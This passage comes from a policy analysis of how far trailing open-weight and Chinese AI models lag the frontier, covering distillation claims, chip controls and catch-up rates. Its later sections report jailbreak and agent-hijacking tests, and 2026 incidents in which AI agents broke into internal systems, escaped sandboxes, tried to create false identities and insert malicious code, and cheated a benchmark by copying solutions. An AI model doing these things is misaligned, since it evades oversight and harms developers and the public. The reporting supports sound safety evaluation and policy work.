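| Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, March 2026 | China, closed | 149.1 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Almost 8 months |
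| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | US, open | 140.8 | o1, December 2024 | About 8 months |
| Meta's Muse Spark, April 2026 | US, closed | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2 months |

The table shows that keeping a model closed doesn't by itself bring a Chinese developer closer to the frontier. It also shows that an American developer can publish a model well behind the frontier, as OpenAI chose to do two days before it released GPT-5. But four models are too few to establish a pattern, and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored less than a point below GPT-5.

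Raschka finds a similar difference among open-weight models. Amazon, which had kept its Nova models closed, published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, and Ergo became the best American open-weight model. On 3 December it was 177 days behind the frontier, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

Meta's two-month lag matters for designing an agreement because, if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alone had stopped in February 2026, Meta would have caught up by April. Meta's model is closed, so this would not have made the capability available to everyone, but the three companies would have had a rival that was free to continue.

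The largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 with its 2.8 trillion parameters, need expensive hardware, so publishing the weights doesn't immediately let everyone run them. In August 2025 Epoch estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. A hobbyist therefore lags further behind the frontier than a criminal group that can rent a server.

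### How far behind Kimi K3 was in hacking

The most detailed evidence on a single trailing model comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026 and updated in August. The two institutes used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University containing 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model has to build the most powerful attack it can, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its own choosing.

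K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. The gap with the leading models is sharper in the stages reached. K3 never got as far as running its own code, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The testers also ran "The Last Ones" ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) for each run:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
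|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten runs | Not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two most reliable |

The institutes did not estimate the lag in months, but CAISI's previous results allow a rough minimum. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored GPT-5.5 at 41 per cent on ExploitBench, which K3 did not match. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 12 weeks before K3's launch. If the two sets of runs are comparable, K3 was more than 12 weeks behind in building attacks.

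Any single figure for K3's lag is misleading, because K3 got little more than halfway on average but completed the whole attack once. An attacker who can try repeatedly may care only that it sometimes succeeds. However, the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately built a route through it.

K3 is closer to the leaders in general rankings than in hacking, and the reason is uncertain. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects the result with the American allegations of distillation. That would make sense if the public versions of American models refuse many hacking requests, since a developer copying them can learn only from the answers it receives. But CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

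### Models the leaders have not released

All these estimates start the clock when a leading model becomes public, or at least when its developer discloses it. A leader usually has the capability earlier. Let a be the time a leader keeps its model before release and b the time a follower keeps its own. Then

true lag = public lag + a − b.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Anthropic released a comparable model. If Anthropic had held its model for 60 days before release and Moonshot had held K3.1 Pro for 20, the true lag would be 104 days. These holding periods are hypothetical, since neither company regularly publishes such dates.

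The few known delays between training and release suggest that a can be large. Cloutier and colleagues say OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable to the public in June. They conclude that longer safety testing does not explain the recent fall in catch-up times, because long delays are not new. Two cases are weak evidence, but they do not suggest that the delays have grown.

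Epoch includes only models with enough public benchmark results, so a model that stays private may never enter the comparison. Its table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no score, so that system can't lengthen the measured lag, however good it is. Followers may have private models too, and if they held theirs back for longer than the leaders did, the true lag would be shorter than the measured one. But a company that wants to show it is catching up has little reason to delay a release.

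Mythos also shows that the right starting date depends on the promise. GLM-5.3 was out by 21 August 2026, when Cloutier and colleagues discussed it. This comparison assumes that it had the hacking skills that mattered in Mythos. By that date, Anthropic had had those skills for about six months, based on the training date Cloutier and colleagues assumed. The world had known about them for more than four months, since the April announcement, but Fable had been on general sale for only ten weeks. For a promise to stop training at that level, the six-month interval would have started in February. Software makers could start repairs only in April, when Anthropic gave selected defenders access.

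### How hard the testers try

Estimates can also understate how capable trailing models are. Getting the best performance out of a model requires finding suitable instructions, tools and settings, which testers call elicitation. The developers of closed models do much of this themselves. AISI did no special elicitation for the open-weight models and thinks its results slightly underestimate them.

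Even the wording of the prompt can affect a model's score. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in mathematics with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Without it, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. On tests where the best models are only a few points apart, that difference could add months to the estimated lag.

The amount of computing allowed in a test can have a larger effect. When Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million, the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, or about 1.8 doublings. At 5.7 months per doubling, that increase is equal to about ten months of progress, more than the whole lag between open and closed models. A tester who gave only the closed models the higher limit would therefore greatly overstate the lag.

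AISI gave both groups the same number of tokens, but the cost of those tokens differed. At the developers' own prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times. Extra attempts help if a model occasionally succeeds, but not if it always fails at the same step.

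Evidence also suggests that the error is modest, at least for the short tasks. AISI repeated the comparison with up to 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 tasks, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed model. CAISI switched off the American models' external safeguards in its hacking tests, so refusals by those safeguards did not make the leaders look weaker. For general ability, unreleased models seem likely to cause the larger error, which would make the true lag longer than the lag between released models.

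### After a sudden jump

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had measured. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag compares GLM-5.2 with models from before those advances. AISI therefore warns that the estimate does not predict whether later open-weight models will make similar advances.

The lag, meaning the time since the leaders had the followers' current score, doesn't immediately change when the leaders jump ahead. Suppose both groups gain one point a month, and on 1 April the leaders stand at 100 and the followers at 95. The lag is five months, because the leaders reached 95 on 1 November. If the leaders release a model that scores 106 later on 1 April, the lag is still five months, but the gap in scores grows from 5 points to 11.

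If the followers keep gaining one point a month, they will reach 106 after 11 months. If the jump came from a method they can copy as quickly as earlier ones, they may get there in five. The lag on 1 April is the same in both cases, so nobody can use it to tell them apart. Even in the slower case, the measured lag stays at five months until the followers reach 100 on 1 September, and then starts to rise.

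There is now some evidence from actual trailing models. In July, K3 completed none of the most serious attacks on ExploitBench. Two months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, the ability they think set Mythos Preview apart. They work for Anthropic, which wants stricter rules for such models, but they also cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

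A model can have the same kind of ability as another but be worse at it. Epoch's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag would place GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of March or April, if Epoch counted back from the date of publication. The jump happened in April, so that range includes models from before and after it. GLM-5.3 may therefore have matched Mythos Preview only in some respects, and the catch-up may have taken longer than the five months Anthropic's comparison suggests.

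One jump in one skill is also a poor guide to the next, particularly if the followers' circumstances change. Tom's Hardware suggested in late November that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricts rented computing power and American companies make distillation harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-month lag on Raschka's index does not yet support that forecast. But Moonshot published the model's weights before the new limits on rented chips, so its score is little evidence of what those limits will do.

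## Whether followers would keep advancing if the leaders slowed

All of these lags date from years when the leaders were going as fast as they could. If the leaders stopped, followers would lose some of the help they now get from them and might need longer to cover the same distance. Followers who kept a fraction f of their old pace would take g / f months to close a lag of g months, so in the earlier example a five-month lag took ten months to close at half pace.

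It also matters when the help runs out. Leaders that stop at level X don't take back the models that got them there. As long as a model at level X is on sale, followers can learn from it until they match it, so f may stay close to 1 for the whole five months and fall only when they try to go further. If the leaders withhold their best model, the help runs out sooner. Suppose the best model on sale is two months ahead of the followers and the withheld one five months ahead. The followers cover the first two months of progress at full pace and the other three at half pace, and reach X after

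2 + 3 / 0.5 = 8 months.

A leader that stops training but keeps selling its best model may therefore gain no time beyond the ordinary lag.

### Learning from the leaders' models

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is the most direct help that followers get, and it can greatly reduce the computing they need. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the computing used to train the teacher. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not level with them. That is plausible, because a model has less to learn from its teacher as it approaches the teacher's ability.

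If the leaders stopped, followers would have no new frontier models whose outputs they could train on, but the existing models would remain, and some of them are open. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Moonshot could not have prevented this by closing an account, because anyone can run K2.5 privately.

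Distillation may also matter less than it did. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026), who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, writes that distillation probably explains much of how open models have kept up. But he expects it to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score. If he is right, a stop by the leaders would set followers back less now than it would have two years ago.

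### The Kimi K3 allegation

The most prominent accusation of distillation is Michael Kratsios's claim that Moonshot copied Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. On 22 July 2026, he attributed the claim to information held by the government (The Standard, *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*). He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform for this purpose, which let it avoid detection by switching quickly between ways of reaching American models (quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*). A day later, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers were pointing to a lack of evidence for the claim.

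Outsiders have found circumstantial evidence. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a screenshot in which K3 calls itself Claude, and an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, which found that K3 did this in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included Claude's words. It doesn't show that they came from Fable, because an older Claude model or text other people posted online could have had the same effect.

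The dates cast doubt on the allegation. Anthropic began selling Fable to the public in June, and the US government had it withdrawn about a month before Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July. That left Moonshot little time to copy Fable, except perhaps in a late stage of training. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May, but this is only a rumour. The Decoder linked K3's weak hacking scores to distillation, but the scores are little evidence of it, since training a model on less hacking material would produce similar ones.

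The charge is easier to believe if Anthropic is right about Moonshot's earlier conduct. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot.

Moonshot denies distilling K3. Its head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, had already rejected such rumours on 21 July, the day before Kratsios's post, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. The company instead credits architectural changes, which it claims made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian version of a CNN report, says the company also denied the American accusations. The Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's claims "entirely unfounded". China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected them, while arguing that distillation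 is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, from Georgetown University's CSET. The ministry's argument that distillation is common defends the practice but doesn't support the denial.

The important question for a slowdown is how much of K3's ability came from Claude, and neither side has published an estimate. 李 reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who publicly attacked K3, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. Moonshot probably trained on some of Claude's output, but K3 would probably have been a strong model without it.

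### Methods, proof and rivalry

Followers also learn from what leaders publish, although leaders now publish much less. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) compare OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-2 in 2019 with its 2023 report on GPT-4, which disclosed almost nothing about architecture, data or algorithms. They think advances in these areas now spread mainly through leaks, employees who change companies, and rivals who discover the same thing independently. If the leaders stopped, they would no longer supply new discoveries, but their employees could still change companies. A pause might even encourage researchers to leave for a laboratory that was still training.

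Followers also learn methods from each other. Lambert describes Chinese laboratories as deliberately building on innovations their peers publish, whereas in Silicon Valley technical secrets spread through conversations between friends. A halt by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would not affect the exchange among Chinese laboratories.

A follower that knows a method works can commit a large training run to it with less fear of wasting the money. OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024 showed that a model could improve greatly by reasoning at length before it answered. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Cloutier and colleagues see this pattern in every era of language models, with a leader making the advance and others working out how it was done and rebuilding it.

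If the leaders stopped, followers would have to find the next such advance themselves. But they would know about everything up to X, and leaders can hardly stop publicly at a dangerous capability level without revealing that someone has reached it. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it told every rival what to aim for, even though most of them couldn't use the model.

If the leaders slowed, commercial pressure could lead followers either to slow down or to keep advancing. Followers currently have to keep improving to compete with the leaders' models. K3 cost $15 per million tokens of output at launch and Fable $50, according to Fortune, but a low price is less persuasive if the cheaper model falls too far behind. That pressure would ease if the leaders stopped, but followers would still compete with one another, a rivalry Lambert calls brutal because only the most successful open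 models find many users.

The reward for continuing would also grow. A follower that passed a stationary frontier would have the best model in the world, and investors who valued Moonshot at over $20 billion in May would presumably pay for a chance at that. So f could be greater than 1. If a stop made followers a quarter faster, they would close the five-month lag in four months.

### Chips and talent

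Chinese followers have excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, as Anthropic concedes in *2028* (2026), a 14 May policy paper that calls for tighter chip controls. But they lack computing power. The paper cites an analysis of company plans projecting that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

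Chinese developers cover part of their chip shortage with American chips. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot, too, had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used such chips in Thailand. These supplies don't depend on whether OpenAI or Anthropic is training a new model, and if the leaders bought fewer chips during a stop, there might be more for everyone else.

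### Old levels and new ones

A follower with a fixed stock of chips can still advance, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each chip. Pilz and colleagues explain that each dollar spent on computing buys more model performance over time, because hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better. The cost of training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

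Falling training costs have two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. If costs fall to a third in a year, a follower with $30 million can train a model that would have cost the leader $90 million the year before. But the leader can stay ahead by spending its $90 million on a model that would previously have cost $270 million.

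This simple version assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that developers use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax each assumption. The gap widens when leaders keep their best methods private and increase their spending much faster than others, as they have done (GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train and GPT-4 reportedly up to $100 million). Publishing a model's weights immediately closes the gap for anyone who can run the model.

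They also consider what happens when better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so leaders had little left to gain and others could catch up. A voluntary stop would create a similar ceiling. The leaders would give up the performance effect, while the access effect would keep bringing a given capability within reach of smaller budgets. On this model, followers catch up even if they have nobody left to copy, but how long it takes is uncertain.

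### How fast the old levels get cheaper

Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a level that someone has already reached. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated a fall of about three times a year. They started from a formula for a model's error in predicting text:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

Here L is the error, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and E is the part of the error that no model can remove. Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each piece of text count for more every year, and fitted the rate of increase to models from 2012 to 2023. The faster the increase, the fewer parameters and the less text a later model needs to do equally well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two estimates close to theirs, a guess by Amodei of about four times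 a year and a calculation by Gundlach and colleagues of about three times a year, based on the falling price of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware.

Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, leaving out the later stages in which developers now make many of their gains. In a second paper, from December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimate a rate of about sixfold a year, using a single scale of ability built from many benchmarks.

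MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. It groups models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on a general capability index. For each score, it fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute required fell 16-fold per year on the median line and almost 60-fold per year on a weighted average of all the lines.

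Some of the lines are based on very little data. At a score of 50, the requirement fell by a factor of about two a year, but that rate came from only two models, released five weeks apart. At a score of 45, it fell by a factor of about 30,000 a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When the author excluded them, the median was still 16, while the average fell to 44. The same reader suspected that newer models do better partly because developers tune them to the benchmarks, but agreed that a factor of three a year was too low. The author personally forecast a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

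Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10 times, with a range of 2 to 50. Its writer, who worked on some of the earlier estimates, calls the evidence shoddy.

The differences matter a great deal to a follower with few chips. If the requirement falls k times a year, a follower with a tenth of the computing that the leader used to reach X needs

12 × log 10 / log k months

to reach it too, provided its own computing stays fixed.

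| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Estimate | Wait for a follower with a tenth of the computing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 25 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 15 months |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 12 months |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 10 months |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months |

If the follower also doubles its computing power every year by adding chips, threefold annual progress has the effect of sixfold progress, and the wait falls from 25 months to 15.

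Most measured lags are shorter than any wait in the table. If better methods cut the computing needed only threefold a year, a follower five months behind would need 63 per cent of the computing the leader had used. Companies as short of chips as Moonshot and DeepSeek seem unlikely to have that much, so either methods improve much faster or followers are getting help.

Followers may well be getting help from the leaders, and the high estimates of their progress include it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives distillation and the example of a successful leader as reasons catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier. The threefold estimate leaves out distillation, so it may be closer to the truth for followers on their own. If progress fell from 16 times a year to three when the leaders' help ended, f would be log 3 / log 16, or about 0.4, and a five-month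 lag would last between 12 and 13 months.

That is probably too long, because it counts the whole difference between the two estimates as help from the leaders. Some of the difference comes from better training after the first stage, which followers already know how to do. Epoch AI also notes that some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models.

But followers with small budgets may not get the full benefit of new methods. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If other advances work this way, a company that can't enlarge its training runs will improve more slowly than the published rates suggest.

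### Slowing followers without their consent

Governments could try to lower f. Anthropic argues in *2028* that Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier by getting access to American chips and distilling American models, and that stopping both might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It proposes more money for enforcing export controls, limits on foreign data centres, tighter rules on chipmaking equipment, a law stating that covert distillation is illegal, and more information-sharing between American companies. Restricting chips and preventing distillation would reinforce each other, since distillation also takes computing power.

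Amodei thinks a longer lead would make restraint possible. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months of that time making its own systems safe, though he said the plan might not work. The plan is attractive because it doesn't require Moonshot or Beijing to agree to anything. It would partly replace a commitment by the followers with a limit on what they can do.

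According to a study that Anthropic cites, stronger restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. At that ratio, a follower with fixed computing power would wait 24 months if catch-up progress is a little over threefold a year, and 12 months if it is elevenfold. Anthropic's range is therefore reasonable on the low and middle estimates of catch-up progress, but at 60 times a year the wait would be only seven months. The comparison is rough, because a country's total computing power is a poor guide to how much one company puts into one model.

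A longer lead also takes time to build. If Chinese followers dropped to half the leaders' pace, a five-month lead would grow by half a month every month, reaching one year after 14 months and two years after 38. Counting from Anthropic's May 2026 paper, it would reach two years in the summer of 2029. The lead would grow this quickly only if the leaders kept going at full speed, so the controls have to produce most of the increase before a slowdown begins.

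The assumption of half pace has some support, since Moonshot reportedly expects that its major releases would take at least twice as long without any overseas computing. But chip controls and action against distillation work only on some followers. Chip controls aimed at China don't slow Amazon, Mistral or Meta, which was two months behind in the spring of 2026. Action against distillation protects closed models, but anyone can still distill from Kimi K3 because its weights are openly available. A slowdown that relied on these measures would still need agreements or laws to cover American and European followers.

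Anthropic is an interested party, and it also bases its claims about distillation largely on its own records. Both are reasons to want an independent estimate of f before anyone plans a long stop around it.

### Whether controls produce substitutes

The main objection to chip controls is that they push China to replace American chips with its own. When Jordan Schneider interviewed Amodei for ChinaTalk, he raised Nvidia's version of this objection, that every chip Nvidia cannot sell in China creates demand for Huawei. Amodei agreed that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but said this was too slow to matter because he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest.

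Anthropic adds that the controls did not cause Beijing's big chip programmes, because Beijing launched them before the controls began. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show what Chinese AI companies would have bought without the controls. A company that can get Nvidia chips has much less reason to help Huawei improve its own.

Developers can also use software to make up for restricted hardware. The first American controls, in 2022, limited how fast chips could both calculate and exchange data. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip with slower connections that it could legally sell to China. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic noticed quite early that training methods could get around the slower connections. Washington closed the loophole in 2023, but by then DeepSeek had reportedly obtained H800s. Moonshot now claims that a new training method gets as much from 20 trillion tokens as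 it would otherwise get from 40 trillion, halving the cost of a model of a given quality. Antena 3 reports that K3 has raised doubts about both the controls and the belief that frontier AI needs enormous data centres.

Anthropic answers that better algorithms multiply computing power but cannot replace it, and that finding them takes many experiments, which also need chips. This explains persuasively who stays ahead, since a leader with ten times the chips can also use Moonshot's published methods and get more from them. But leaders that have stopped are not using their advantage, and the followers only have to reach X. Every method that Moonshot or DeepSeek invents to cope with a chip shortage brings X closer for them and, once they publish it, for every other follower.

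Over a year or two, export controls on chips probably slow Chinese developers more than the search for substitutes speeds them up, since the companies complain of the shortage. Over ten years, the search for substitutes could help them more than the controls hurt them, and the United States would be unable to withhold chips that China makes for itself. Amodei's case for the controls therefore depends on his belief that the decisive years will be over by 2030.

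## Which dangers trailing models bring when they catch up

Some follower will probably reach level X eventually. The danger this brings depends on why the leaders stopped there. Misuse requires a model that can do the damage and an attacker who can get hold of it. Loss of control depends on what a system can do, how its developer trained it and how its operator runs it. The danger that one state or company will dominate the rest depends on the size of its lead, so it can shrink as others catch up.

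Take the earlier example, in which the leaders reach X on 1 January and stop, and a follower publishes an equally capable open-weight model on 1 June:

| Danger | What sets it off | Situation on 1 January | What changes on 1 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A fixed level of ability, and access to it | Outsiders can use the ability only through the leaders' safeguards, if at all | Anyone with the hardware has it, without reliable safeguards |
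| Loss of control | Ability, training and the way people run the system | A few companies run such systems | Many more operators run them, with whatever precautions they choose |
| Domination | The size of the lead | The leaders alone have X | The leaders lose their advantage, and someone else may pull ahead |

If the leaders guard their models well, there may be little danger of misuse until the follower catches up on 1 June. Its arrival may also end the danger that the leaders dominate everyone else. The follower can therefore defeat the purpose of a stop or serve it, depending on which danger the stop was meant to prevent.

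### How well open models refuse

Developers can train a model to decline certain requests, and they can add filters, monitoring and account bans around it. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, which AISI says are often easy to reverse. Tests of open models mostly show how well these refusals hold up against users who haven't tried to remove them.

In 2025, DeepSeek's models offered very little protection against misuse. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published that September, compares three of them with four American models. The testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek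 AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights locally, so any filters on DeepSeek's own service did not affect the results. That seems the right way to test an open-weight model, since a criminal can run the weights locally too.

Even an 8 per cent chance of getting an answer may be enough for an attacker who can keep asking. If attempts were independent, thirty of them would get at least one answer 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.92^30). A closed model's developer can at least notice the failed attempts and close the account, so refusal rates understate the difference between closed and open models.

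CAISI examined Z.ai's GLM-5.2 more thoroughly in July 2026, comparing it with American models with the safeguards ordinary customers encounter. It wrote 30 plainly malicious hacking requests and posed them directly and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, each of which allowed up to 300 turns to build a working attack. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the biological answers were accurate.

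British tests found much the same for hacking. AISI reports that safeguards left its evaluations of recent open-weight models "largely unimpeded". DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of the short tasks, but not firmly enough to prevent the test. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack a simulated network. This does not show that K3 has weaker safeguards than its American rivals, because the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure what those models could do.

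Better refusals would not fully solve the hacking problem, because defenders and attackers often make the same requests. Anthropic can check who is asking, but a downloaded model's refusals can depend only on the request itself.

Requests about biological weapons are less likely to be innocent. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* describes tests in which Mindgard, a security company, jailbroke two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. The models then discussed biological weapons and assassinations and offered ideas of their own. Mindgard did not establish whether any of the information would work, so the tests are better evidence that the models fail to refuse dangerous requests than that they can help someone build a usable weapon. Moonshot told the BBC that it was reviewing the findings and talking to Mindgard.

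Followers do better at a different kind of security, which protects the user from attackers. An agent that reads email can find hidden instructions from a stranger and follow them, which testers call hijacking. NIST found that agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away their users' passwords. Nine months later, none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests, although attacks tailored to the model succeeded sooner than they did against closed American models. Publishing the weights does much less damage to this kind of security, because the person running the model wants to keep the protection.

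### Safeguards that might last

Researchers are looking for safeguards that keep working after a model's weights are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods and concludes that none yet provides reliable assurance.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data looks like the most promising safeguard, because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Several teams have used filtering to greatly reduce what models know about biological threats. One filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents. But a filter tried on OpenAI's gpt-oss had little effect, and a model may still be able to use information it never learned if a user supplies a scientific paper containing it.

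Nobody knows how well filtering training data works for hacking, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. Moonshot has now tried it on a large scale. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning exercises but kept general coding skills. This is more than most trailing developers have reported doing. Outside testers will have to measure how much hacking ability the model lost, since a model that understands code well may work out where the code is weak.

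Another approach is to train a model so that later modification cannot easily restore a dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have overcome even the best of these methods with several hundred steps of further training. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge. Casper and colleagues also doubt that a stronger method would stop a determined attacker, because thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

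A developer can also release a model in stages, watching how people use it before making the weights public. Moonshot did something like this with K3, and British and American testers published their assessment before the weights were due. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot set a deadline of 11 days after the announcement for publishing the weights. That is enough time for a preliminary test but very little to act on a bad result.

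Most developers say little about these methods. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training the model to resist modification or releasing it in stages, and only the report for OpenAI's gpt-oss included a test of what the model could do after hostile modification. The reports for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the methods. Casper and colleagues note that a company may use a method without reporting it, but outsiders then can't know whether it worked.

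### The 2026 incidents

The clearest loss-of-control incidents so far have come from the leading companies and Meta, which trails them only slightly. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that OpenAI's agents breached the company's internal systems during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Researchers later discovered that the agents had also built their own message board. Anthropic and Meta separately reported that models had escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test them. Axios does not mention a similar incident at Google.

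According to the same article, the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. The actions included attempts to create false online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the others. We can't conclude that Mythos 5 is more prone to such behaviour without knowing how often the institute ran each model.

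The conditions of the tests also contributed. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* traces the escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to mistakes in setting up their test environments, and reports that the models were either unreleased or running with weakened safeguards. Ordinary customers were therefore not using the same systems. But a sandbox is supposed to hold a model whose behaviour nobody yet trusts, and developers use unreleased models internally every day.

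These incidents support the view that leading developers encounter loss of control first, which is one of Amodei's reasons for starting with them. More capable models can do more with a security gap. They also work longer without supervision, so they have more chances to find one.

### Safer, or less closely examined?

In August, Moonshot's K3 joined the models known to have escaped their testing environments. Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, reported that K3 had found loopholes in its sandbox and reached the internet. Frontier Security, an American research firm, had been testing K3's defensive skills. According to Business Standard, the sandbox blocked incoming connections but not outgoing ones. K3 detected this and copied the benchmark's solutions from GitHub, without breaking into anything.

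The government tests of hacking skill put K3 well behind the leading models. Yaron Singer, the head of Frontier Security, told Bloomberg that K3's lack of guardrails "makes this a very good hacking model", according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. But evading the testing environment does not show that K3 is very good at hacking, since it used a connection that somebody had left open, and Singer himself called its behaviour "specification gaming", meaning that it met the letter of its task by cheating.

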